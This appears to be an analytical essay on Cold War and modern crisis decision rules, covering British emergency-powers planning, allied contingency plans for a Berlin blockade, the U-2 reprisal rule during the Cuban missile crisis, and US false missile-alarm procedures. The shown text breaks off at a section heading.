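In 1939 the government could see war coming and used the last days of peace to pass its law and activate its plan. Mason thinks Britain may never have such a period again, because a modern adversary would begin with disinformation, cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, long before anyone fired a missile. If so, a plan that starts only when somebody declares a Precautionary Stage would start too late.

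Recent events give this argument some force. The Cabinet Office lists a growing number of Russian attacks below the threshold of war among the past year's events. If such attacks justify the Precautionary Stage, Britain should have declared it already. If they do not, Russia can keep adding to them one at a time, and there may never be one that clearly differs from those before it.

The problem is older than Mason suggests. Cold War planners expected hundreds of Soviet commandos to slip into Britain before the fighting started, and they worried about undersea cables and oil rigs. According to Waller, they planned to guard more than 400 sites with over 65,000 troops. They still assumed that a period of international tension would come first, because a large war requires moving large forces. That remains true, as Russia's build-up before the invasion of Ukraine showed. Britain may get less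 notice than Poland would, because the first attack on an island might come from missiles or hackers, neither of which requires massing troops at a border. But it would be strange to start a war with a nuclear power this way without any preceding crisis.

Ministers did not know that the days after 29 July 1914 would be the last days of peace, and most of the Cabinet hoped to stay out of the war. It declared the Precautionary Period anyway, because the measures were inexpensive and the procedure was familiar. Today's ministers have no such familiarity, and no government has been willing to use Part II of the 2004 Act in more than twenty years. They may well have a few days' warning of a likely war and not act on it, for fear of alarming the public or looking foolish if nothing happens.

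Planners can reduce the problem for practical precautions by relying less on a single declaration. If a cable were cut, patrols of the other cables could begin automatically, and an attack on one power station could put guards on the rest, without anyone having to announce that the country was heading for war. The opening part of the War Book listed urgent measures for the time before the Precautionary Stage, though ministers still had to approve them. Tying small measures to particular events would also prevent an adversary from benefiting by staying just below a single threshold.

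Emergency law is harder to divide up in this way. The Bill drafted in 1963 would have validated regulations that ministers had already made under the royal prerogative, in case an attack came before Parliament could act. Mason also treats the prerogative as a last resort, but he points out that this use of it has not been tested since the Human Rights Act 1998. His main proposal is to put as many powers as possible into the Defence Readiness Bill and leave the rest in a second bill, kept in draft, which Parliament could debate as a crisis approaches. That second bill depends on warning time that he doubts Britain will have. If he is right, Parliament has to debate and pass the powers in peacetime, and the government has not yet introduced the first Bill.

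## Allied plans for a blockade of Berlin, 1958 to 1963

The Soviet bloc could increase pressure on West Berlin in small steps for years without committing a clear act of war. American, British and French troops had occupied West Berlin since 1945, but the city lay deep inside East Germany, a Soviet ally that the West did not recognise. According to a history from the US National Archives, everything the city used, from coal to soup, came through only because the Soviet bloc allowed it, and the two sides tested each other over access almost daily.

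In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany, which would then control the Western access routes to Berlin. East German guards could demand a new stamp one month and an inspection the next. The autobahn was the most vulnerable route. The Army Heritage Center Foundation's *The Berlin Brigade and the Allied Right of Access* explains that formal agreements with the Soviets confirmed Western rights to use the railways and three air corridors, but not the autobahn.

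Small steps work against a defender who weighs each one separately. Suppose that access to Berlin is worth 100 to the allies, that the East Germans can take it away in 20 steps worth 5 each, and that resisting any step carries a risk of war that the allies count as a loss of 10. The allies would resist a full blockade, but under the cost-loss rule they should let each step pass, and after 20 such decisions they have lost access to Berlin. They can avoid this if they find responses that they count as a loss of less than 5, or if resisting one step discourages the rest. They can also set a trigger based on the total number of steps already taken.

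### LIVE OAK's probes and airlifts

The three Western powers set up a military planning group called LIVE OAK in April 1959 under General Lauris Norstad, the American who also commanded NATO's forces in Europe. A group of ambassadors in Washington coordinated the planning, and West Germany joined that group in 1961.

LIVE OAK's main tool was the *probe*, a convoy sent along the autobahn to find out whether the other side would stop it. NATO's *Berlin Contingency Planning* (1965), a background paper for officials, describes probes of three sizes. The smallest was a non-combat party that would turn back at any obstacle. A somewhat larger one could return fire. The largest had about 150 men and 35 vehicles, and could clear small obstacles but would turn back at large ones.

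A probe was both a response to pressure and a way to get better evidence. In November 1961, Norstad told President Kennedy that he wanted the first probe to establish that the other side was denying access by force, and if possible to make it use soldiers to do so, according to a record in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume XIV, Berlin Crisis, 1961-1962*. The Allies would then have indisputable evidence of force instead of an argument about paperwork.

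But a probe could easily be inconclusive. A planning paper of August 1961, which the CIA has since put online, warned that the East Germans could stop small forces by obstruction, without fighting. If a broken-down lorry blocked the road and the convoy turned back, it would be hard to say that anyone had used force. A train was even less useful as a probe, because it needed a clear signal and an East German guide on board.

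In his draft planning instructions of November 1961, also published by the CIA, Norstad considered what might happen if the other side fought the probe. The other side could wipe it out, or the West could enlarge the battle by sending a larger force to rescue it. The Soviets might also attack West Berlin or carry the fighting into NATO territory. Norstad thought any of these developments could be "explosive".

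LIVE OAK also planned for larger forces. A battalion group of about 1,300 men from Helmstedt, on the West German side of the border, or one of 1,000 from Berlin, could seize a stretch of about 7,000 yards. The next larger force was a division of 13,000. A probe from Helmstedt needed about 48 hours to start, and the Helmstedt battalion group needed about eight days. The division might have needed 14 days, even with NATO already on high alert.

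The steps in the air were smaller. Military pilots could fly the civilian airliners, military transports could replace the airliners, and a full airlift could supply the garrisons or the whole city. Fighters would wait outside the corridors and enter only after the allies had lost a transport aircraft.

### NATO's catalogues: BERCON and MARCON

A convoy of 150 men would not break a determined blockade, and a larger battle would involve all of NATO. So in October 1961 the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments meet, agreed on instructions for broader plans. The instructions, which the alliance's secretary general circulated in *NATO Planning for Berlin Emergency* (Stikker, 1961), called for a "catalogue of plans" from which political leaders could choose, and for responses that gave Soviet leaders as many chances as possible to pause and reconsider.

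Norstad's headquarters responded in March 1962 with the BERCON (Berlin contingency) series of plans. NATO's *Berlin Contingency Planning* (1962) sets out the options. ALPHA ONE would have sent fighter escorts with every flight, and ALPHA TWO would have started a major air battle for control of the sky over East Germany. The CHARLIE plans were for ground attacks, ranging from one reinforced division on the autobahn to a corps of up to four divisions. BRAVO would have exploded about five small nuclear weapons in the air over military targets away from built-up areas, as a demonstration. DELTA covered action at sea.

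NATO's Atlantic naval command added the MARCON series of plans that August. The steps ranged from shadowing Soviet bloc merchant ships, through hindering, boarding and seizing them, to a blockade. Naval action could put pressure on the Soviet Union in places where the West was stronger than it was on the road to Berlin.

Norstad's staff acknowledged weaknesses in their own plans. They thought superior Communist forces could and probably would meet each operation very soon after it began, except for the big air battle. They thought the air battle had an excellent chance of military success, but also a "dangerously high probability" of provoking a major Soviet reaction, up to nuclear war. The nuclear demonstration would bring almost no military advantage and might give the Soviets an excuse for a much larger strike. The naval plan had little to do with Berlin and might set off submarine attacks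 on allied shipping worldwide. Soviet troops might respond to any of these plans by taking West Berlin.

The Council approved both catalogues on 31 October 1962, three days after the Cuban missile crisis ended, but only in principle and for planning purposes.

### "Poodle Blanket", phase by phase

Pentagon officials had been working since the summer of 1961 on the order in which to act, which a catalogue does not provide. Burr (2010), in *Why is "Poodle Blanket" Classified?*, recounts how their papers got their names. The original set of moves and countermoves was so bulky that someone called it the "Horse Blanket". A shorter "Pony Blanket" followed, and then a "Poodle Blanket" of a few pages, which Kennedy sent to Norstad on 20 October 1961. It became National Security Action Memorandum 109, which set out the American government's preferred order of actions in a Berlin conflict.

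In September 1962, the United States, Britain, France and West Germany agreed on a fuller plan with four phases. The Office of the Historian's *Report by the Military Sub-Group of the Washington Ambassadorial Group* reproduces it.

Phase I opens when Soviet or East German action, "administrative or other", interferes with access to Berlin by land or air. The allies respond to each kind of harassment with measures they have agreed beforehand where possible. If the interference puts continued access in doubt, they launch a probe "without delay", using a platoon on the autobahn or a plan called JACK PINE to keep aircraft flying.

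Phase II begins if the probe shows that the other side is using force to deny access. The allies then apply every pressure short of offensive combat. They protest in Moscow, restrict the movement of Soviet bloc officials, harass shipping and tighten economic measures up to a full embargo. Meanwhile NATO mobilises, above all in central Europe. France wanted to delete a reference to action at the United Nations, but *Berlin Contingency Planning* (1962), the text Stikker passed to the Council, kept it.

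Phase III would begin if access was still blocked. The four governments would then draw on the BERCON and MARCON catalogues, starting with non-nuclear operations that Moscow could not mistake for an attack on its nuclear forces or an attempt to overthrow East Germany. They might fly outside the corridors, send a limited ground force along one main route, or impose a naval blockade. If that failed, they could enlarge the operation, add another, or turn to nuclear weapons. They accepted that general war would be imminent by then, whichever option they chose.

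Phase IV covers the use of nuclear weapons. In the American memorandum, it begins if the Soviets "continue to encroach upon our vital interests" despite the first three phases. The responses range from a few selective strikes meant to show determination, through limited use on the battlefield, to general nuclear war. The four-power version has only one sentence on this phase, about events moving into a new phase. Burr observes that the ambassadors used general language to cover a dispute they could not settle.

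Many small restrictions could add up to the "in doubt" condition for launching a probe, but nobody had defined how much doubt was enough. Phase II had no time limit, and the planners saw advantages in staying in it, because mobilisation might persuade Moscow better than an attack would. They wanted the Soviets to be able to back down and were willing to help them cover up the retreat, but they did not say which pressures would stop if access was only partly restored.

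### The argument over binding

Kennedy wanted an agreed order of responses without a timetable. In his letter of 20 October 1961 he told Norstad that nobody could fix the time of each step in advance, because nobody could predict when the Soviets would act or what each response would lead to. The four-power version added that governments should decide at the time, because much would depend on how the Soviets had reacted to earlier moves, on public opinion, on how far each side had mobilised, and on the danger of setting off a revolt in East Germany.

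Norstad thought even this was too much of a script. When he met Kennedy that November, he said the paper was ambiguous, contradictory and full of jargon, and that he could not use it to instruct his planners. He argued that they should plan for such steps but "cannot plan on them". He drafted his own instructions, and Kennedy sent back comments for his guidance in another White House letter on 5 December.

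They were still arguing the following September. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, summarised the dispute in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. Norstad preferred a list of possible actions in no particular order, because he feared that a written sequence would leak and expected it to divide NATO. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, replied that it was only a framework for planning. Nitze was right that the paper bound nobody, but officials who have negotiated a sequence for a year are likely to use it whether or not it fits the situation, which supports Norstad's preference for an unordered list.

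The allies disagreed more deeply about nuclear weapons. Norstad objected that he might need means that the sequence reserved for Phase IV, and the French and West Germans also favoured using a few nuclear weapons earlier. The West Germans had good reason to dislike a long conventional battle. Norstad reported that they feared losing Hamburg to a quick Soviet thrust, and his staff admitted that in a major attack NATO's forces would fall back well to the west, leaving large cities lightly defended.

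Kennedy at first dismissed the question of early nuclear use as theoretical. According to Burr, his secretaries of state and defence persuaded him otherwise. They argued that if Washington accepted early use, it could no longer press the Europeans to build up conventional forces. They also doubted that any head of government would approve nuclear use quickly, whatever European defence officials said about it as a deterrent. Kennedy had argued in his letter that Moscow would not believe the nuclear threat unless it saw that NATO would also fight at a lower level. This is a sound use of Schelling's point about commitment, because each small fight makes the next threat easier to believe.

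Norstad's headquarters was the main advocate of pre-delegation. It wanted NATO on a high state of alert before any BERCON operation, but many alert measures needed national approval. In March 1962 it asked governments to drop as many of these approval requirements as possible, "particularly in the cases of France, Germany and Denmark", and to let the commander order selected measures himself. It also wanted naval commanders to receive authority to use tactical nuclear weapons in self-defence at sea as soon as governments approved the riskier naval plans.

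Governments may have held back because the measures included censoring private communications, requisitioning property, and placing mobilised national units under NATO command. A cabinet that allowed a foreign general to start them would have given up much of its control over whether the country went to war. In December 1962 the Council took note of the proposals and referred them to further talks with each government. The BERCON papers, which NATO revised as late as 1967, still contained the same request naming the same three countries.

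Under NATO's 1961 instructions, "decisions by governments at the time" would govern the execution of every plan. In war-book terms, BERCON and MARCON were prepared options. Even approval for planning could be hard to get. In January 1965 the three powers had still not approved the harassment of ships at sea, because Britain had reserved its position on merchant vessels.

The governments delegated some smaller powers to LIVE OAK's commander. He could assemble the Helmstedt probe on his own authority, but he needed permission even to assemble the Helmstedt battalion. From 1962, he could also send a military transport aircraft as a probe, take control of civil flights and begin a military air service, but he could not attack targets on the ground. This division was reasonable because a convoy took two days to prepare, which left ministers time to talk, while a blocked air corridor might need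 a response within hours.

### The Wall

On 13 August 1961, East Germany closed the border between East and West Berlin and began building the Wall. The US Defense Department developed more than 120 contingency plans during the 1961 crisis, but according to AICGS's *Alliance Relations and Berlin* (2021), none anticipated this.

The planners had prepared for attempts to keep the West out of Berlin, but East Germany built the Wall to keep its own people in. NATO's instructions named three objectives: the security of the Western garrisons, the freedom and viability of West Berlin, and access to it. The Wall removed no garrison and blocked no convoy, so it met none of the triggers for a response. The Council agreed on these objectives two months after the border closed, so by then the omission of movement between the two halves of the city was deliberate, and the allies had decided not to fight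 for it.

Many West Berliners saw this as abandonment. Their mayor, Willy Brandt, wrote to Kennedy that the closure was the most serious event in the city since the blockade of 1948. He said the Allied commandants had taken only "delayed and not very vigorous steps". The Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961* quotes his warning that the city could become "like a ghetto". But his government was also cautious that day, and advised people to carry on with their normal tasks.

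Better planning might have produced a quicker protest, but probably not a different outcome, because no available response could have reopened the border at a risk the allies would accept. But the Western powers had defined what they would defend so carefully that they also showed where an opponent could act safely. Kennedy had spoken publicly in July about defending West Berlin, so Khrushchev could tell without seeing a secret plan that the commitment did not extend to the eastern half.

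### Tanks, aircraft and convoys

In October 1961, East German police began asking American officials in civilian clothes for identification at the Friedrichstrasse crossing, known as Checkpoint Charlie. General Lucius Clay, Kennedy's special representative in the city, responded by sending armed escorts and then tanks. Soviet tanks faced them on October 27, and both sides pulled back the next morning.

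That afternoon Norstad cabled Washington that he needed a clear decision at once. The allies could move forwards, backwards or perhaps sideways, he wrote in *Telegram From the Supreme Allied Commander, Europe (Norstad) to Secretary of Defense* (1961), but could not stand still. He had to ask for instructions in the middle of a confrontation because it was over passports in East Berlin, and the allies had spent more than two years planning for a crisis over access to West Berlin.

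He did have one firm order, which was that his troops were to use force if the East Germans sealed the Friedrichstrasse gate and offered no other crossing. He had also told the local commander to be ready to knock down four or five other gates. This was the nearest thing in Berlin to an automatic response, but the East Germans could have avoided it easily by opening another crossing. Norstad doubted that the allies could reasonably fight if the other side closed this gate and opened another, and Kennedy seemed to agree.

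The Americans had also chosen a poor place to resist. British officials already showed their papers, and the American mission in Berlin had recommended some time earlier that American civilians do the same. Norstad complained that Washington took so long to consider this that the Americans came close to using force for a practice nobody really supported. According to a retrospective account in the US National Archives, only Americans in uniform continued to enter East Berlin without identifying themselves to the East German police. The mission now preferred that civilians stay out altogether. It conceded that the allies could not resist "salami tactics" in East Berlin, but hoped that refusing to show papers there would leave Moscow unsure what the allies would do on the autobahn.

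The air corridors were a better test because the plans covered that kind of access. Early in 1962 Soviet aircraft began to harass Western flights, and Soviet controllers claimed parts of the corridors for their own use. The allies kept flying. That September the four governments wrote that a quick and determined response had deterred further interference. They were trying to persuade the rest of NATO to accept their plan, so their account is not neutral, and it does not show why the Soviets stopped. Their explanation is plausible, though, because continuing to fly took little effort, denied the Soviets what they wanted, and left them to decide whether to shoot.

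In October and November 1963 the dispute moved to the autobahn. Soviet officers held up American convoys, in one case for almost two days, because the soldiers refused to get out of their trucks to be counted. As at Friedrichstrasse, the dispute was about procedure, and no written agreement covered the road, so it was hard to say which procedure was correct. The convoys eventually got through without fighting. Kennedy's White House had expected disputes of this kind. A list kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) includes separate presidential memoranda on the Friedrichstrasse crossing, the air corridors and the harassment of convoys.

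### What the planning achieved

The routes to West Berlin stayed open, and the allies never went beyond Phase I in responding to a particular act. The plans may have deterred a blockade, or Khrushchev may have lost interest in one after the Wall stopped the flight of East Germans to the West. The plans were top secret, so they could deter only through what Moscow could see. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, hoped that NATO's acceptance of the sequence would be a signal, but troops were a more visible one. According to a CIA account of the crisis, Washington put half of its bomber wings on 15-minute alert and prepared three army divisions for deployment to Europe. The United States had begun the kind of build-up that belonged to Phase II before anyone had blocked a road, and this probably impressed Moscow more than any BERCON plan did.

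The planning was more clearly useful inside the alliance. It exposed the disagreement over early nuclear use while there was still a year to argue about it. It also showed that Kennedy, who had the final say, had not mastered the options. After a briefing in July 1962, a White House aide noted that Kennedy "never clearly understood" where the BERCON and MARCON plans fitted in. Kennedy's staff arranged a better briefing for August, organised around the Poodle Blanket sequence, which he already knew.

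The allies did worst against changes that were too small to call a blockade and that they did not make the effort to reverse. Their airliners normally flew below 10,000 feet in the corridors, even though this was less safe, particularly for jets. The Western powers claimed the right to fly at any height, but by 1965 they had not used it for six years.

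## The American rule on U-2 losses over Cuba, October 1962

The allies argued for years about how to respond to a blockade of Berlin. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and his advisers took a few minutes to agree how they would respond to the loss of a reconnaissance aircraft. Four days later they lost one, but Kennedy did not carry out the plan.

The crisis began on 14 October 1962, when an American U-2, an unarmed spy plane that flew at about 20 kilometres, photographed Soviet ballistic missiles in Cuba. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" to stop ships from bringing in more. The U-2s kept flying because American officials needed to know how soon the missiles would be ready to fire. The planes flew within range of surface-to-air missiles operated by Soviet crews.

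### What Kennedy approved on 23 October

Kennedy's crisis advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, met at ten in the morning. The day before, Kennedy had asked his secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, what to do if a U-2 was lost. According to the transcript edited by Zelikow, May and colleagues, McNamara replied that Strategic Air Command, which flew the planes, would follow each one minute by minute and could report a loss to Washington within about 15 minutes. He said eight aircraft on alert could then destroy the missile site within two hours of the loss, so that the government could announce the loss and the strike almost together.

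JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962) record the rule that Kennedy approved. If there was a "clear indication" of hostile action, his advisers expected to recommend immediate retaliation against the most likely missile site. Kennedy would decide, and McNamara could decide for him only if Kennedy was unavailable and the evidence of "hostile Cuban action" was very clear. On the tape, Kennedy explained that he wanted to be sure the U-2 had not simply malfunctioned. The committee also expected, without finally deciding, that it would have to deal with all the surface-to-air missiles in Cuba if attacks continued after the first reprisal.

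This was a prepared option rather than a default response, though with a strong presumption that Kennedy would use it.

One participant warned that they were very unlikely to identify the site responsible, then added that this did not really matter. That makes sense if the strike was meant to send Moscow a message. Kennedy expected from the start that the other side might answer the reprisal by strafing the crowded airfields in Florida, and he asked for photographs of them that afternoon to see what targets they offered.

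The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had been drafting a rule that morning that was slower to call for a strike. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JSC meetings, October 23*, they would have continued with one or two flights a day after a first loss. After a second, they would have asked whether the rate of loss was acceptable and, if not, attacked every site. At 11.25 their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, came back from the White House with Kennedy's version, which replaced theirs. The chiefs' rule would not have required a strike after the loss on 27 October.

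### The loss of Major Anderson

Shortly after midnight on 27 October, an American ship in the Florida Strait detected that Soviet air defence radars near Havana had come on. The National Security Archive (2008), drawing on research by the journalist Michael Dobbs, reports that three of the U-2 flights planned for that day did not take place, but Major Rudolf Anderson's went ahead. Later that morning another American aircraft detected the type of radar that guides missiles, but its crew could not warn him. Two missiles hit his plane near Banes, in eastern Cuba, in the late morning Washington time, killing him.

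McNamara had expected to hear of a loss within 15 minutes. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, an officer told the Joint Chiefs at 2.03 p.m. only that a U-2 was 30 to 40 minutes overdue. The missiles had hit it more than two and a half hours earlier, so the two hours allowed for the whole reprisal had passed.

The Executive Committee met at four. Anti-aircraft guns had fired on several low-flying reconnaissance planes that day, and President Kennedy was inclined to wait and see whether it happened again before responding. McNamara then mentioned, in the middle of another argument, that the U-2 had been shot down, according to the transcripts in *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987). Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, had not heard. Taylor said the pilot was dead and the plane had come down near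 a missile site.

McNamara and Taylor both wanted to destroy the site the next morning. Bundy asked whether they could do it that night, but McNamara said it was too late. Their main argument was that Washington had to keep watching the missile sites, and it could not keep sending pilots over Cuba if the defenders could kill them without consequences. Kennedy saw the difficulty, but pointed out that the next pilot would still be exposed to all the other sites.

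He also wanted better evidence, and asked whether Havana had said that it shot the plane down. McNamara thought the probabilities were good enough, since the site's radar had apparently been operating while Anderson was overhead. He added that they wanted "an excuse to go in tomorrow" and attack the site. His standard was looser than the "very clear" evidence that Kennedy had required of him on the 23rd. *Memorandum from Thomas L. Hughes (INR) to Rusk, October 27*, a State Department intelligence paper, could not rule out a fighter aircraft as the cause. On 28 October the CIA judged a missile more likely but still allowed that the pilot might have run short of oxygen, according to a paper quoted in Travis Air Force Base's account of Anderson's death.

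The advisers were more certain about who was behind the attack. U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department said that undisciplined Cuban gunners might fire on their own, but that if a Russian missile crew fired, it was "not any accident". Hughes likewise supposed that Moscow wanted to stop the flights and push Washington to negotiate. Vice President Lyndon Johnson came closest to another explanation when he said he worried that "some crazy Russian captain" might fire. But he was talking about a plan to drop flares over the sites at night, and nobody applied the idea to Anderson's plane.

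### Kennedy's decision to wait

While Kennedy was out of the room, McNamara described where a series of reprisals might lead. American planes would come under fire every day and shoot back, and within a few days the United States would have to launch an all-out attack on Cuba. That would almost certainly lead to an invasion. The Soviets would then probably attack the American nuclear missiles in Turkey, and NATO would have to respond against the Soviet Union. McNamara concluded that the United States should disable the missiles in Turkey before attacking Cuba. His reasoning was also a good argument against the first reprisal, which he himself had recommended an hour or two earlier.

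Llewellyn Thompson, the committee's expert on the Soviet Union, thought that destroying one site might make Moscow back down. He cared more about a private letter from the night before, in which Khrushchev seemed to offer to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A second, public letter had since demanded that the Americans also remove their missiles from Turkey. Kennedy had already written back to accept the first offer, and he wanted to give Khrushchev time to answer.

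At 6.30 p.m. Taylor asked the Joint Chiefs whether they should destroy a site. Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, said no, because they had little to gain and a lot to lose. Earle Wheeler, the head of the army, feared that Khrushchev might fire a nuclear missile. Taylor told them that if retaliation had been wise on the 23rd, it should be just as wise on the 27th. According to the notes of the meeting, he had misremembered what the chiefs recommended. LeMay and his colleagues objected only to a small attack, and wanted a full air attack on Cuba by Monday.

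The Executive Committee met again at nine. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, asked about the site thought to have shot down the plane, and Kennedy answered that they did not yet know whether that site was responsible. He wanted to "keep tomorrow clean", so low-flying planes would go out on Sunday but nobody would attack a missile site that day. If the planes came under fire and Moscow had not given a satisfactory answer, Kennedy was ready to attack all the surface-to-air missile sites on Monday. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) also records that the Americans would shoot at any aircraft that attacked the reconnaissance planes.

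The new rule was harder to trigger than the rule of October 23, but it called for a much larger response. It also made the response depend on diplomacy, which the earlier rule had not mentioned. Kennedy also kept up the pressure by calling up 24 air reserve squadrons, with about 14,000 people who would be needed for an invasion. But he did not approve a draft message to Khrushchev about the lost plane.

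Earlier that evening Robert Kennedy had met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy told him privately that the missiles in Turkey would probably be removed in time, and warned that delay was dangerous. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* reports that Kennedy said some of the generals were "itching for a fight".

At about 9.30 the next morning, Moscow Radio broadcast Khrushchev's decision to dismantle the missiles. The CIA's *Memorandum of Executive Committee of the NSC Meeting on Sunday 28 October* (1962) records that the United States flew no reconnaissance missions that day. The new rule was therefore never tested.

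### Who gave the order to fire

Moscow had not ordered the attack. The historian Serhii Plokhy, writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reconstructs the decision from the recollections of Soviet officers. General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba, had forbidden his men to fire on American aircraft without his direct order. He had kidney disease and had gone to rest after a sleepless night. Two of his deputies, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, watched Anderson photograph their positions for more than an hour. They could not find Pliyev, so Grechko gave the order to fire, saying that he and Garbuz would probably both have to answer for it.

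Plokhy writes that Moscow had explicitly told its forces not to fire unless attacked. But Garbuz, as quoted by the National Security Archive, said Pliyev had asked the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, more than once for permission to shoot down spy planes and had received no answer. Garbuz had an obvious interest in describing his orders as unclear, but in both accounts nobody in Moscow approved this shot.

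The next morning, Malinovsky reported to Khrushchev that the regiment had fired to keep the photographs out of American hands (Ivanov and Malinovsky, 1962, *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev*). He did not state in the report who gave the order. Malinovsky told Pliyev only that he had been "too hasty". According to one of Khrushchev's aides, Khrushchev was much more worried because a mid-ranking officer had been able to take such a step.

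Each side had reserved the decision to use force for one man, Kennedy for the Americans and Pliyev for the Soviets in Cuba. The Americans had named McNamara to decide if Kennedy could not be reached. Pliyev's order named no substitute, and his deputies made the decision themselves.

The American rule applied if someone had attacked the plane on purpose, and someone had. But a reprisal was useful mainly as a message to the Soviet leadership, which had not chosen to attack. Gunfire at the low-flying planes seemed to confirm that the leadership had made that choice, although Cubans had probably fired those guns. The Cuban gunners and the Soviet generals had the same reason to shoot, since both expected an American invasion at any moment. The constant American flights overhead had helped convince them that one was coming.

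The situation had also changed since the 23rd. Photographs taken on the 27th showed missiles on their launchers, and a possible settlement was under discussion. A reprisal now risked a nuclear response and could wreck the negotiations, so the loss of a U-2 called for a different decision than it would have on the 23rd.

In early November, when Kennedy asked how they would respond to another loss, Taylor proposed a better rule. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Record of the 21st Meeting of the Executive Committee*, he said they would stop the flights, try to find out whether the Soviets had ordered the attack, and strike a missile site only if they had. But the officials answering that question would probably have got it wrong. On 19 November Brubeck circulated an intelligence paper, in *Memorandum for members of the NSC Executive Committee from Brubeck, November 19*, which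 still said that Moscow would "almost certainly" have ordered any such missile attack.

### Did secrecy make the waiver cheap?

Kennedy may have prevented a war by waiting. Plokhy reports that when Khrushchev asked his colleagues on 28 October to approve the withdrawal, he told them he had ordered a retaliatory strike in case of an attack. Nobody knows whether destroying one anti-aircraft site would have counted as an attack. The intelligence paper of 19 November found no great risk of a Soviet military reaction to a limited reprisal, even one that killed Soviet soldiers. But it was written after Khrushchev had backed down, and it assumed that he would now take fewer risks. On 27 October, destroying the site would have done little to protect the next pilot, so even a small chance of a nuclear exchange was a good reason to hold back.

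This outcome depended on Kennedy being available that afternoon. If he had been out of reach, the decision would have passed to McNamara, who wanted to attack at dawn and considered probable evidence sufficient.

Kennedy had never publicly threatened to destroy a missile site if he lost a U-2. On 23 October the committee had agreed to say that surveillance would continue, but not to say how it would respond to an attack. The Soviets could therefore see that he had not retaliated, but not that he had set aside his own rule. This weakens the objection that a government which does not carry out its threats teaches its opponents to ignore them. McNamara made a version of that argument on 27 October, before he brought up the U-2. He thought it would look too weak to stop the flights and also let a Soviet ship through the quarantine.

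Secrecy therefore limited the harm from waiving the rule but did not eliminate it. On the 27th the administration had said publicly that it would take counteraction against any interference with the flights. At the afternoon meeting, one unidentified speaker also seemed to recall telling NATO that the United States would strike back at the missile sites. Both statements would have begun to lose credibility if the crisis had lasted another week with no reprisal, but Kennedy had to explain his restraint for less than a day.

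The drawback was that a secret rule could not deter the first shot. Grechko and Garbuz did not know that Washington planned to respond with eight aircraft. Knowing this might have made no difference to them, because they already expected a far larger attack, but a public warning might have led Moscow to give Pliyev a clear answer. Kennedy had meant to deter the second shot by announcing, after the first reprisal, that the United States would destroy every site if it lost another plane. When he called off the reprisal, he also lost the occasion for that announcement.

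If the rule had been public, Kennedy would have had to choose on October 27 between a strike he thought unwise and a visible retreat during negotiations. He was right not to announce a response in advance for a first loss, when both the cause and who was responsible were uncertain. By early November, McNamara said, Washington had told the Soviets that they were responsible for any attack on an American plane. This warned them without committing Kennedy to a particular response.

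Secrecy also let American officials commit to not responding. A CIA memorandum on a meeting held after the worst of the crisis records a decision to send low-flying planes over a Soviet bomber base and the missile sites, and to do nothing if one was lost. If the Soviets or Cubans had learned of this decision, they would have had much less reason to hold their fire.

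## False missile alarms and the decision to launch, 1979 to 1983

A president told of incoming Soviet missiles would have had a few minutes to decide what the warning meant, compared with the several hours Kennedy had to interpret the loss of one aircraft. By the late 1970s, American officers followed a procedure that resolved most warnings before they reached the White House. It also let them protect the nuclear forces long before anyone could decide to use them.

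### From the satellite to the President

A missile fired from a silo in the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Satellites that detected the heat of its engine gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Radars in the far north would then detect the missile about 15 minutes before impact. For a missile launched from a submarine near the coast, the radars of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes of warning.

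The system used satellites and radars together because the same event is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. Satellites detect heat, which things other than missiles can also produce, while radars track solid objects.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes how the warnings reached four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and that centre's backup in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data straight to all four. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results.

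If anything looked like a launch, duty officers at the four posts joined a telephone conference, and NORAD's commander judged whether North America was under threat. If it might be, more senior officers joined a second conference. Only a third conference would bring in the President. The table shows how many conferences of each kind the officers held between January 1979 and June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number held |
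|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | To account for a harmless event or a change to the sensors | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers and NORAD's commander | To judge whether North America was under threat | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | To assess the threat and start protecting the forces | 4 |
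| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the President | To decide how to respond | 0 |

At a missile attack conference, the President could have launched before the Soviet missiles landed, or waited and retaliated with whatever survived. Robert Gates, who worked on the White House staff at the time, later said the President had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Waiting would have removed the risk of starting a war over a computer fault, but a real attack might have killed the President or cut his communications with the forces.

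By the autumn of 1979, the Pentagon had recently added an option to the nuclear war plan for launching missiles while an attack was under way. Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, opposed it that autumn. According to the National Security Archive, he thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack, and he pointed out that American missiles would hit empty silos. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, the following June, Odom likened the nuclear war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces and leaders that could survive a large attack, so that the President could choose when to respond rather than having to do so in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

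### What the conferences counted

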